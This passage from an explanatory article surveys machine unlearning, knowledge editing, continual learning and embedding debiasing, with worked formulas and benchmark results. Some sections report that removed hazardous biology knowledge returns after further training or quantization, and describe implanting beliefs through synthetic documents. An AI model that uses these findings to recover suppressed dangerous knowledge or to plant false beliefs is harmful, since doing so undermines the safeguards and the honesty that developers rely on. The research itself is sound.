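Starting from a network already trained on public images reduced this loss. In one such test with ten shards, accuracy by the same measure was less than a point below a single model's. But sharding the later data doesn't help someone whose picture was among the public images.

Developers could reduce retraining further by putting the data of people most likely to withdraw it into a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make the system less fair. People whom a model treats badly may be more likely to withdraw, so their data would be grouped in shards that shrink as people leave.

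SISA has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help with existing language models such as Meta's Llama 3. It would also be expensive at that scale, and large models gain a lot from learning from all their data together. Liu suggests a less elegant solution, in which companies could collect deletion requests and carry them all out the next time they retrain their models, which they do periodically anyway. A legal deadline would stop them from waiting too long.

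### Certified removal for simple models

Some models allow a shortcut that avoids retraining. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops one for linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Their training loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Deleting an example changes the bowl slightly, and a calculation called a Newton step estimates where the new lowest point is. For a model with one weight w, it is

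w_new = w − g/h

where g is the slope of the remaining loss at w, and h is its curvature.

For example, a model might use a single weight, w, to predict the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, with a loss of ½(w − x)² for each number x. The best weight is the average, 6. If someone withdraws the 12, the remaining loss has a slope of 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 at w = 6 and a curvature of 3. Subtracting the slope divided by the curvature from the old weight gives 6 − 6/3 = 4, exactly the average of 2, 4 and 6.

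The step is exact here because the loss is a parabola. For most classifiers it is slightly off, and the error might reveal something about the deleted example. The method adds random noise to hide this error, which gives an approximate guarantee, with an ε and a δ. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) aims to extend such guarantees to data with many features. Its definition lets the guarantee fail for some datasets, provided the chance of getting one is small.

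The loss of a deep network has many low points instead of one, so the same step has no such guarantee. "Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" (2019) partly addresses this by training a network on public data and applying certified removal only to a simple classifier on top of it. As with SISA, the guarantee doesn't cover the public data.

### Training a language model to forget

For a large language model, developers usually start from the finished weights and fine-tune them. Xu and colleagues write the quantity that most of these methods try to make small as

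λ_f L_forget(w) + λ_r L_retain(w) + γ Ω(w, w₀)

The first term is low when the model has moved away from the forget set. The second is the model's ordinary loss on examples it should keep. The optional third term penalises moving too far from the original weights w₀. The numbers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term matters.

Gradient ascent is the simplest choice for the first term. It reverses the ordinary training update on the forget set. Each step then changes the weights to raise the loss on some forget-set text and lower it on some retain-set text.

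Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss can rise without limit. If the model gives a forget-set answer the probability p, its loss on that answer is −log p. Reducing p from 100% to 1% raises the loss by about 4.6, and so does reducing it from 1% to 0.01%, although the model had almost stopped giving the answer already. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing the model, and the damage can spread until the model writes nonsense about everything, which researchers call catastrophic collapse.

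*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a fix. It borrows from a way of fine-tuning chatbots in which people pick the better of two answers and the model learns from both. Here the forget-set answer is treated as the worse one, and there is no better one. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the answer, the loss for each example is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss can't fall below zero, which limits how much the model can gain by lowering it. With β = 1, an example at first pushes on the weights as hard as it would under gradient ascent. By the time p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, the push is only about 2% as strong. As β approaches zero, the push stops fading and the method becomes gradient ascent. However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than the gentler method does.

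Other methods change what happens inside the model. As a language model reads a passage, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a method called representation misdirection. The developer picks some layers and a random target v, then trains the model to reduce

|a(x_f) − v|² + |a(x_r) − a₀(x_r)|²

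where a gives the activations now and a₀ gives those of the original model. The first part scrambles the activations for a forget-set passage x_f, so later layers have little to work with. The second keeps the activations for a retain-set passage x_r as they were. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for unwanted text at right angles to the original ones.

### Invented authors

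To find out whether any of this amounts to unlearning, researchers need to compare the result with a model that never saw the forget set, but pretraining a large language model again for each test would cost far too much. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, no model can have learned about them in pretraining. A researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on all 4,000 questions, then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors from it. The result should match a second copy fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

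The benchmark gives two main scores. Model utility measures what the model can still do, including answering questions about the retained authors and the real world. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model matches the copy that never learned about the forget-set authors. It uses a statistical test to compare the probabilities each model assigns to right and wrong answers to the forget-set questions, and a score of 1 means the test found no difference. Maini and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they tried was effective.

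Later methods scored better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for its own method when removing 1% of the authors, but that is only two authors and 40 questions, a sample so small that a test can easily miss a real difference. With larger forget sets, the older methods often removed too much. The resulting answers were mostly nonsense and shared fewer words with the correct answers than those from the copy never trained on the authors. A model not trained on facts about a novelist can still guess that she wrote novels, so it should get a few words right.

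TOFU became the standard test, but Yoon and colleagues point to papers that leave out its most useful part, the comparison model. These papers count an answer as forgotten if the tested model fails to produce it, so a model that refused every question would score very well.

MUSE, a benchmark from 2025, has six criteria and includes a model retrained without the forget set. It uses the retrained model to check for privacy leaks, by testing how easily an outsider could tell whether a text was in the training data. But for memorised passages and facts, it counts less overlap with the original as better, regardless of how much overlap the retrained model has. A method can therefore still score better by suppressing answers that the retrained model would have given.

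### How removed knowledge comes back

Lee and colleagues tested whether getting a model to behave as if it had never learned something is enough to remove what it learned, even in an ideal case. They trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on only the English. The English-only model served as an exact reference for how a model that never learned Korean would behave. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two matched almost perfectly.

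With further training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model. A model that started from random weights and had learned to imitate the English-only model in the same way was about as slow as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

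The formerly bilingual model must have kept something useful in its weights, though not necessarily all its Korean. It may have kept only parts that made Korean easier to relearn. This matters for the formal definition because Yoon and colleagues allow approximate unlearning to be judged by comparing either the models' weights or their behaviour. The imitation passes nearly any test of present behaviour but fails once someone trains the model further.

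Common unlearning methods are even more fragile. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten answers returned when people rephrased a question or asked it in another language. Storing the weights with less precision, which developers do to save memory, can also bring back removed knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can do the same, so a company might accidentally restore that knowledge while adapting a model to its own documents.

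These results partly support the view that models repeat the past, since fine-tuning can change a language model's behavior while leaving much of what it learned in place. But the results don't show that removal is impossible, because the new model trained by imitation continued to lack knowledge of Korean.

### Leaving the data out

A model can't fall back on something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers wanted the models to lack biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Instead of testing for that knowledge directly, they used safer questions about related but mostly harmless science.

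The filter first searched every document for terms on a list. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few to need further checking. A small classifier could then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Many of those must have been harmless biology documents, but the filtered models did about as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data.

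The original test of the missing knowledge was multiple choice with four options, so guessing should get 25% right, but always picking the longest answer got 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

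The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. Still, O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms.

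When the input included a document containing the answer, the filtered models could still use it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and such documents. Adding false biology to the training data didn't help much, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text.

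The biggest practical drawback of filtering training data is that a developer has to know what to leave out before training begins. Filtering can't remove anything from a model that people are already using. If someone discovers that a chatbot can reveal her address, her request to remove it would have to wait for the next model.

### Copying a model without the unwanted part

Other experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest a way to remove unwanted abilities from existing models. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, and companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then distilled it into a student with random weights. The student had little chance to learn abilities that the teacher no longer showed, even if they remained in the teacher's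 weights, but it did learn the ones the teacher still showed. In some tests, the student was nearly as slow to relearn the unwanted ability as a model trained on filtered data.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They mixed its weights w with random noise N:

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. The model is unchanged at α = 0 and is only noise at α = 1. The damaged copy then learns from the undamaged model's outputs until it works well again. A higher α makes the removed knowledge slower to relearn, but the repair takes longer.

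On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting removed what the model had learned as durably as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. People also had to label only about 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted. This could matter more than the saved computation, since filtering means checking billions of documents for unwanted material.

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The method made dangerous knowledge slower to return, but scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A large developer could use far more, but until one publishes the results, the evidence for distillation comes mainly from small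 models.

### Deleting examples and deleting patterns

Bogen and colleagues argue that even retraining a model without the forget set may not give people what they want, because deleting examples doesn't delete a pattern that other examples support. In their best-known example, a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image model's training data, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes remain. Removing those too would leave comic books, spiders, and red and blue clothes. At some point the developer would be removing far more than anyone asked for, and the definition of unlearning doesn't include a stopping point.

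The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, left unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of its training data. The only pictures of him in the data came from people's personal photographs, but the model could still generate images resembling him.

Even after a person's record has been deleted exactly, a model can still reveal what she wanted to hide. Suppose a model uses people's age, job and address to estimate how likely they are to have an illness, and its data include 1,000 people with the same details, of whom 700 are ill. If one of the 700 withdraws her record, 699 of the remaining 999 are ill, so the model's estimate for her falls only from 70% to 69.97%. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user enters some public facts about someone and the model infers that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

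The definition can also require more than people expect. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned from worked mathematics solutions that its developer had no right to use. Making the model fail those particular problems would be easy, but unlearning must also remove any general reasoning ability that it gained from the solutions and that a model retrained without them would lack.

Even a successful removal deletes information only from the model. Modern chatbots also use search indexes, saved conversations and notes from earlier tasks. Xu and colleagues warn that deleted information can survive in any of these and reappear in answers. They conclude that testing the model alone is not enough to show that the whole system no longer holds the information.

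The right remedy therefore depends on what a person objects to. Aslam and colleagues distinguish between a model that never learned something or has had it removed exactly, one that has had it removed imperfectly, and one that retains it but doesn't act on it. A rule that stops the model from estimating anyone's health might serve the patient best, although it removes nothing from the weights. Costeja González won a similar remedy, since delisting a page from search results doesn't delete the page. An artist who objects to a company using her paintings at all needs them removed from the training data, even if the retrained model can still imitate her style from other people's copies.

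## Replacing outdated knowledge

A model trained before Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026 will still name Keir Starmer. A developer can correct this by editing the model's weights, putting a current document in its input, or training it further on newer text. The model should then give the new name however people phrase the question. Answers that depend on who is prime minister should change too, and everything else should stay the same. None of these methods does all of this reliably yet.

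### Changing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing relies on an idea about where models store facts. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward module, which transforms the activations at the current word. The layer adds both modules' outputs to the activations it receives. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the modules that matter when GPT-2 XL completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

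They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the first run, they saved all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the name of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward module's output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention module's.

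Meng and colleagues concluded that these feed-forward modules work like lookup tables. For example, activations representing "the United Kingdom" go in as a key k, and a value v containing facts about the country comes out. A weight matrix W converts each key to its value, so Wk ≈ v for every stored pair. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one such matrix.

To insert Burnham, an engineer would first find the key k\*, by averaging the module's activations at the end of "the United Kingdom" over many short texts. A search then finds a value v\* that leads the model to complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Andy Burnham", while keeping its description of the country as similar as possible. The new matrix is

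Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C records which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Many matrices would turn k\* into v\*, and this one disturbs the stored pairs least. For any other key k, the module's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If the fraction is 0, the edit has no effect on that key. If the fraction is 0.8 for the key that "Britain" produces, 80% of the change carries over, which is what the engineer wants. But if it is 0.3 for the key that "Ireland" produces, the edit also changes the module's output for Ireland.

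On a standard test of 10,000 facts, ROME got GPT-2 XL to give the new answer 99.8% of the time. However, an edit works in only one direction. Editing the model to name Andy Burnham as the holder of an office doesn't change its answer when a user asks what office he holds, because the model then looks up the key for Burnham, which the engineer hasn't edited.

### Facts that follow from an edit

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact, such as a footballer's club, also updates the facts that follow from it, such as his league and country, which may also change. They counted only edits that worked and questions the model could answer before the edit. The table shows ROME's results on GPT-2 for four of their six tests and illustrates each test with the change of prime minister.

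| What the test covers | Example | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | What office does Andy Burnham hold? | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | Where did the British prime minister go to university? | 37.9% |
| Facts reached through something else | Who leads the country whose capital is London? | 37.7% |
| Facts that should stay the same | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | 37.6% |

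The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the model had answered all those questions correctly before the edit. ROME did better on larger models, but across all the models and editing methods, average scores on the full set of tests ranged from only 38% to 66%. Well-known subjects were especially difficult. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which surely include countries.

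Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on Meta's first LLaMA model and found that the model repeated the original answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45%, it avoided answering, for example by writing "unknown", and in the rest it wrote something wrong or irrelevant. The edits had damaged related facts more often than they had left them unchanged.

A network contains no list of what follows from each fact, so editing a fact updates its consequences only where the weights happen to connect them. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes research that predicts how an edit will spread from gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights to strengthen each fact. The more similar the gradients for two facts, the more likely an edit to one is to change the other. But "Burnham is prime minister" and "the prime minister went to Cambridge" may not have similar gradients.

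Cohen and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that doesn't change any weights. They stated the new fact before each question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

### Realistic tests and long series of edits

Early tests overstated how well editing worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to correct their wrong answers to questions. The methods succeeded about 96% of the time by the usual standards of editing research. When an edited Llama 2 model wrote its answers freely, as it would for a user, the average success rate was 38.5%.

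Two testing practices caused most of the gap. One was correcting the model's answer while the model was writing it. If the right answer was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model began with "Albert", the test replaced this with "Wilhelm" before the model generated the next word. The other was cutting the answer off at the length of the right one, which hid that some edited models then kept repeating Röntgen's name or added a false statement. With Llama 3, letting answers run to their natural end reduced ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%.

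Developers would also have to make many edits, since many people besides prime ministers change jobs. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models. A restricted form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, but it also destroyed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on real changes in facts. The researchers compared versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions and answers. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which was designed to insert many facts at once, broke down within the first few hundred edits. The formula for other keys suggests that this happens partly because every edit slightly changes the output for many keys, and these changes add up.

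Newer methods may keep working through more edits. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over 2 million edits, although its stricter tests, in which a language model judged the answers, didn't cover models with that many edits. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's bad results in such comparisons to poor implementation, and recommends going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in ordinary training. But editing causes new problems in models that reason step by step. *CRANE* (2026) found that in models that handle images as well as text, edits deep enough to apply to new wordings also disrupted the format of the reasoning.

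### Putting the new fact in the input

When a chatbot looks up an article about Burnham, the article competes with what the model learned in training. Attention modules can copy "Burnham" from the article, while feed-forward modules add support for "Starmer" from the weights, and both contributions go into the same running total. Suppose the weights add 3 units of support for Starmer and the article adds 4 for Burnham. Burnham then leads by 1 unit on the logarithmic scale that models use, which makes his name about 2.7 times as likely as Starmer's. If the article were less explicit, the model could still output "Starmer".

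In simple cases, models usually follow the text they are given over what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single supplied passage in 94–100% of cases, almost regardless of how certain their own answers were. This isn't always desirable. The paper also cites an experiment in which six models abandoned answers they had learned in training more than 60% of the time after reading a passage, even an irrelevant one.

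Real search results can contain the old answer as well as the new one. An article about Burnham's first day, for example, will almost certainly mention Starmer. According to *BlindToChange* (2026), Kortukov and colleagues found in 2024 that models fail to update their answers from real corrective documents less often than earlier studies had suggested, but that failure is more likely when the model's old answer also appears in the text. *BlindToChange* also describes a study that found that outdated documents make answers worse even when the search returns current ones too.

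*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments in which altered passages were better at changing models' answers about permanent facts than about facts that change regularly. The opposite would be more useful, since facts that change regularly are the ones that most need updating.

Combining documents is another weakness. Thede and colleagues stored all their updated questions and answers and gave each model the two most similar entries before it answered. This worked almost perfectly on the stored questions, as expected, and 78.6% of the time on rephrased ones. Answering took at most twice as long. But accuracy hardly improved on questions that required two updated facts. The search found both facts only 10% of the time, because the question didn't name the thing that connected them. Even with both facts in the input,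 the models combined them poorly.

### Models that know the new fact but give the old one

A model retrained on text about Burnham may still answer "Starmer". Hossain and colleagues call this parametric temporal conflict. They measured it in four small models, using 8,746 real changes of office-holder. Among the changes where a model could produce the newer name, it still gave the older name a higher probability in 4–10%. For heads of state, the rate was up to 23.5%.

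Adding a date to the question was enough to reverse this preference in 61–81% of those cases. Hossain and colleagues also ran the models on the same question with and without a date, and copied the activations at the last word of the dated question into the undated one. Copying them at a single upper layer switched the answer to the newer name in 72–85% of cases. Their automatic detector for questions with this problem performed close to chance, so a developer would have to add the date to every question.

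Whether the question includes a date also matters. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished all its districts, which made almost every address in the country outdated. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on this reform and found that at least 20 knew about it. When asked about old addresses without a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

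Many chatbots already receive today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that software places before a conversation. When Phan and Nguyen put the date there and switched off step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68–100% of addresses. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never did so. These results come from single runs on 80 addresses, in a comparison the researchers added after seeing their main results, so the exact figures may not replicate. Still, they suggest that a model given today's date may not use it.

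Phan and Nguyen also gave models passages from before and after the reform together. Small models that hadn't learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models that had. The five also differed from the small ones in size or developer, so knowledge of the reform may not fully explain the gap.

### Old functions in new code

Programmers build software with libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using it, and remove it later. SciPy, a library for scientific work, removed its histogram function this way and told users to call the one in another library, NumPy.

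Models learn deprecated functions from the large amount of old code in their training data. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls, so even new training data can teach a model to write outdated code. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 37.4% of the library calls that GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform when given the new information. They collected 270 library changes made after December 2023 and asked 11 models to write short programs using them. When the models were given only a note describing the change, 74.6% of the programs adopted it at least partly, and 42.6% of those ran. With full documentation, 66.4% ran. Having the models reason first or check their own work raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage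 points.

Outdated patterns explain only some of these failures. When programs didn't adopt a change, 42.1% of the errors were omissions and 16.4% were uses of the old function. The models were often bad at using something unfamiliar. The models tested included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current failure rates are probably lower.

Software can also find and replace deprecated calls after the model writes them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that this leaves the outdated knowledge in the weights, where it can produce the same mistake again. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) instead trains a model to use the replacement for each old function. This reduced deprecated calls without harming the model's general coding ability. For programmers, a simple automatic check may be good enough,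 because a list of deprecated functions exists and a program that calls a removed function will crash. When a chatbot names the wrong prime minister, there is no crash to reveal the mistake.

### Further training and forgetting

Developers can teach a model thousands of changes at once by training it further on news from after July 2026. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to a number, and then to add two. After a single round of practice at adding two, the network could no longer add one properly. This happens because training reduces the network's error on the new examples without taking into account its error on the old ones.

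Forgetting is still a problem for recent models. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 31 billion weights to change their answer about a fact, for example to say that Lyon is the capital of France. The training included 500 questions on other subjects to limit the damage. They tested facts connected to the changed one by up to five links, such as a shared person or place. The models now gave wrong answers in 36% of about 139,000 cases they had previously gotten right. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were the most likely to go wrong.

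The changes in this experiment were deliberately false, so they contradicted much of what the models had learned. A true update, such as Burnham's appointment, might do less harm. But it is unclear why a model that learned about Lyon should forget something five links away, and similar names explain few of the errors.

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model trained further on a second large collection of web text could match one retrained on both collections. They used 5% old data and adjusted the size of the training steps. Zhang and colleagues found that penalising a model during training for changing its answers about a small set of popular facts also reduces forgetting.

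Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, doesn't require keeping the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2017. After the first task, the developer saves the weights wᵢ\* and estimates the importance Fᵢ of each, based on how strongly a small change in it affects the model's outputs. Training on the new task then minimises

L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

where λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the new task needs two weights to rise by 1 in total, and it doesn't matter which one moves. If their importance is 10 and 0.1, the smallest penalty comes from raising the first by about 0.01 and the second by 0.99. The new task uses the weight that the old task hardly needs.

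Both remedies can also protect outdated knowledge. Starmer will still be the prime minister in a replay set's old news articles, and the weights that produce his name may get a high importance score. A developer can filter the replay set or add dates to it, but first has to know which facts have changed.

### Changing fewer weights, or changing them less

Developers can also reduce forgetting by limiting how much of the model changes. LoRA, a common technique, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When Thede and colleagues used it on their Wikidata changes, it worked well for about the first 100,000 questions, but accuracy later fell to its starting level or below. Blending the additional weights from each period with the earlier ones prevented most of this decline. Madaan and colleagues had found that averaging past weights made models worse at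 handling future data, but Thede and colleagues aimed to keep old facts as well as new ones.

Lin and colleagues (2025) went further in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model had a large memory with many slots, of which it used only a few for each word. During fine-tuning, they updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned the new facts, its score on a set of older questions fell by 11%. With LoRA it fell by 71%, and with ordinary fine-tuning by 89%, although all three methods taught the new facts about equally well. However, most existing models don't have such a memory.

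The choice of training examples matters too. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared fine-tuning on written examples with on-policy reinforcement learning, which uses only the model's own attempts. Both taught new tasks equally well, but reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. A common measure of this distance is

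Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old)

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the model originally gives the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Switching entirely to the first answer moves the model a distance of log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2, while switching entirely to the second moves it log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6. Reinforcement learning mostly reinforces the first answer because the model tries it more often, but written examples may use the second. When the researchers chose written examples that kept the distance as small as possible, fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

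This is encouraging for teaching skills, but less so for replacing facts. A model that almost never answers "Burnham" will rarely be rewarded for it, so someone has to supply the name first.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network trained for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell apart two of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photograph collection, using 600 pictures of each, then trained the same network on thousands more pairs. Later pairs were no harder on average, yet accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's.

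In another experiment, a larger network learned 100 categories of image, five at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end it was about 5 percentage points less accurate than a new network trained on all 100 categories from scratch. Over long training, some of a network's units stopped responding to any input and so stopped learning. Weights grew very large, and many of the remaining units came to do similar things.

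Dohare and colleagues' remedy was to keep resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to random values. If the rate is one in 10,000 per training step, a layer with 500 units has one reset about every 20 steps. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn over thousands of tasks. These networks were much smaller than those behind modern chatbots, and they switched tasks many more times than a chatbot does before its developer replaces it. The results matter most for a single model meant to keep learning for years.

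### Writing documents about the new fact

In ordinary training data, an important fact appears in many forms. News stories report a new prime minister, interviews mention the job in passing, and biographies connect it with the rest of the person's life. Developers can imitate this by having a language model write thousands of varied documents that treat the new fact as true, then fine-tuning on them. The same technique can teach a model about the character its developer wants it to have.

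In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested how well such facts take hold, using false statements that the models couldn't have learned elsewhere. They checked whether a model used the statement in related tasks, including estimates that depended on it only indirectly, and whether it stuck to the statement when challenged or asked to look for errors in its own answers. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to see whether the implanted statement looked like things the model had learned as true or as false.

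Training on synthetic documents often passed these tests, while editing the weights directly and stating the fact in the prompt did not. The training worked less well for statements that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Those statements were easier to dislodge, and their activations could still be distinguished from those of true statements. Burnham's appointment should be an easy case, since it contradicts one outdated fact and fits everything else.

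More text doesn't guarantee that a model will draw the right conclusions, however. *BlindToChange* cites a 2025 study by Li and Goyal in which models memorised an update but still failed questions whose answers depended on it indirectly. Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness after direct edits, though varied training documents can include some of the consequences explicitly.

### Comparing the methods

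| Method | Cost | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights | Little computation for each fact | The edited question and similar wordings, but few consequences | Older methods fail within hundreds of edits |
| Adding text to the input | No training, but slower answers | Whatever the text states, with trouble combining documents | Lasts only while the software keeps finding current text |
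| Further training | The most computation, plus new documents | Potentially the widest, especially with varied documents | Stays in the weights, but may damage other knowledge |

On the day Burnham took office, about the best a chatbot's developer could do was add a current article to the input and put the date in the question. Further training takes longer but is worth doing later, partly because Phan and Nguyen's results suggest that models that have already learned about a change are less easily misled by old documents. Direct editing is harder to recommend for either the immediate or the later update until realistic tests show that newer methods still work after thousands of changes.

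## Changing old behaviour and values

A developer can correct the name of the prime minister by writing down the new answer. A prejudice is harder to correct because it can affect thousands of answers, including many that never mention the group concerned. Developers usually try to change such tendencies by fine-tuning, and researchers disagree about whether this revises what a model absorbed from old text or only hides it. If fine-tuning does revise it, the change should also appear in situations unlike the training examples, and a little further training shouldn't undo it.

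### Taking gender out of word vectors

This dispute is older than chatbots. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, and simple arithmetic on the vectors can complete analogies. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported that in an embedding trained on Google News, this arithmetic completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

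They compared ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and found a single direction g that accounted for most of the difference within the pairs. If a word's vector w has length 1, then w·g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. To neutralise a word such as "nurse", they removed that part and restored the length to 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / |w − (w·g)g|

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother", kept their gender. American crowd workers then judged 150 analogies that the embedding produced for "she" and "he". A majority considered 19% of them stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. The embedding now matched "doctor" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and it did about as well as before on standard tests.

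*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the bias remained after debiasing. A made-up embedding with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. The first number is the word's position along the gender direction, with positive values closer to "she". The second reflects another aspect of how people use the word.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
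| receptionist | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) |
| boss | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

After the change, no word leans towards "she" or "he", but the second number still sorts the words into the same two groups.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers in which such traces can remain. Gonen and Goldberg had a program sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without giving it any gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% after. A classifier trained on some debiased words could predict the original lean of others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. Another method, which trained new vectors with gender confined to one removable number, left similar traces. A program for sorting résumés could use these traces much as Amazon's models used the verb "executed".

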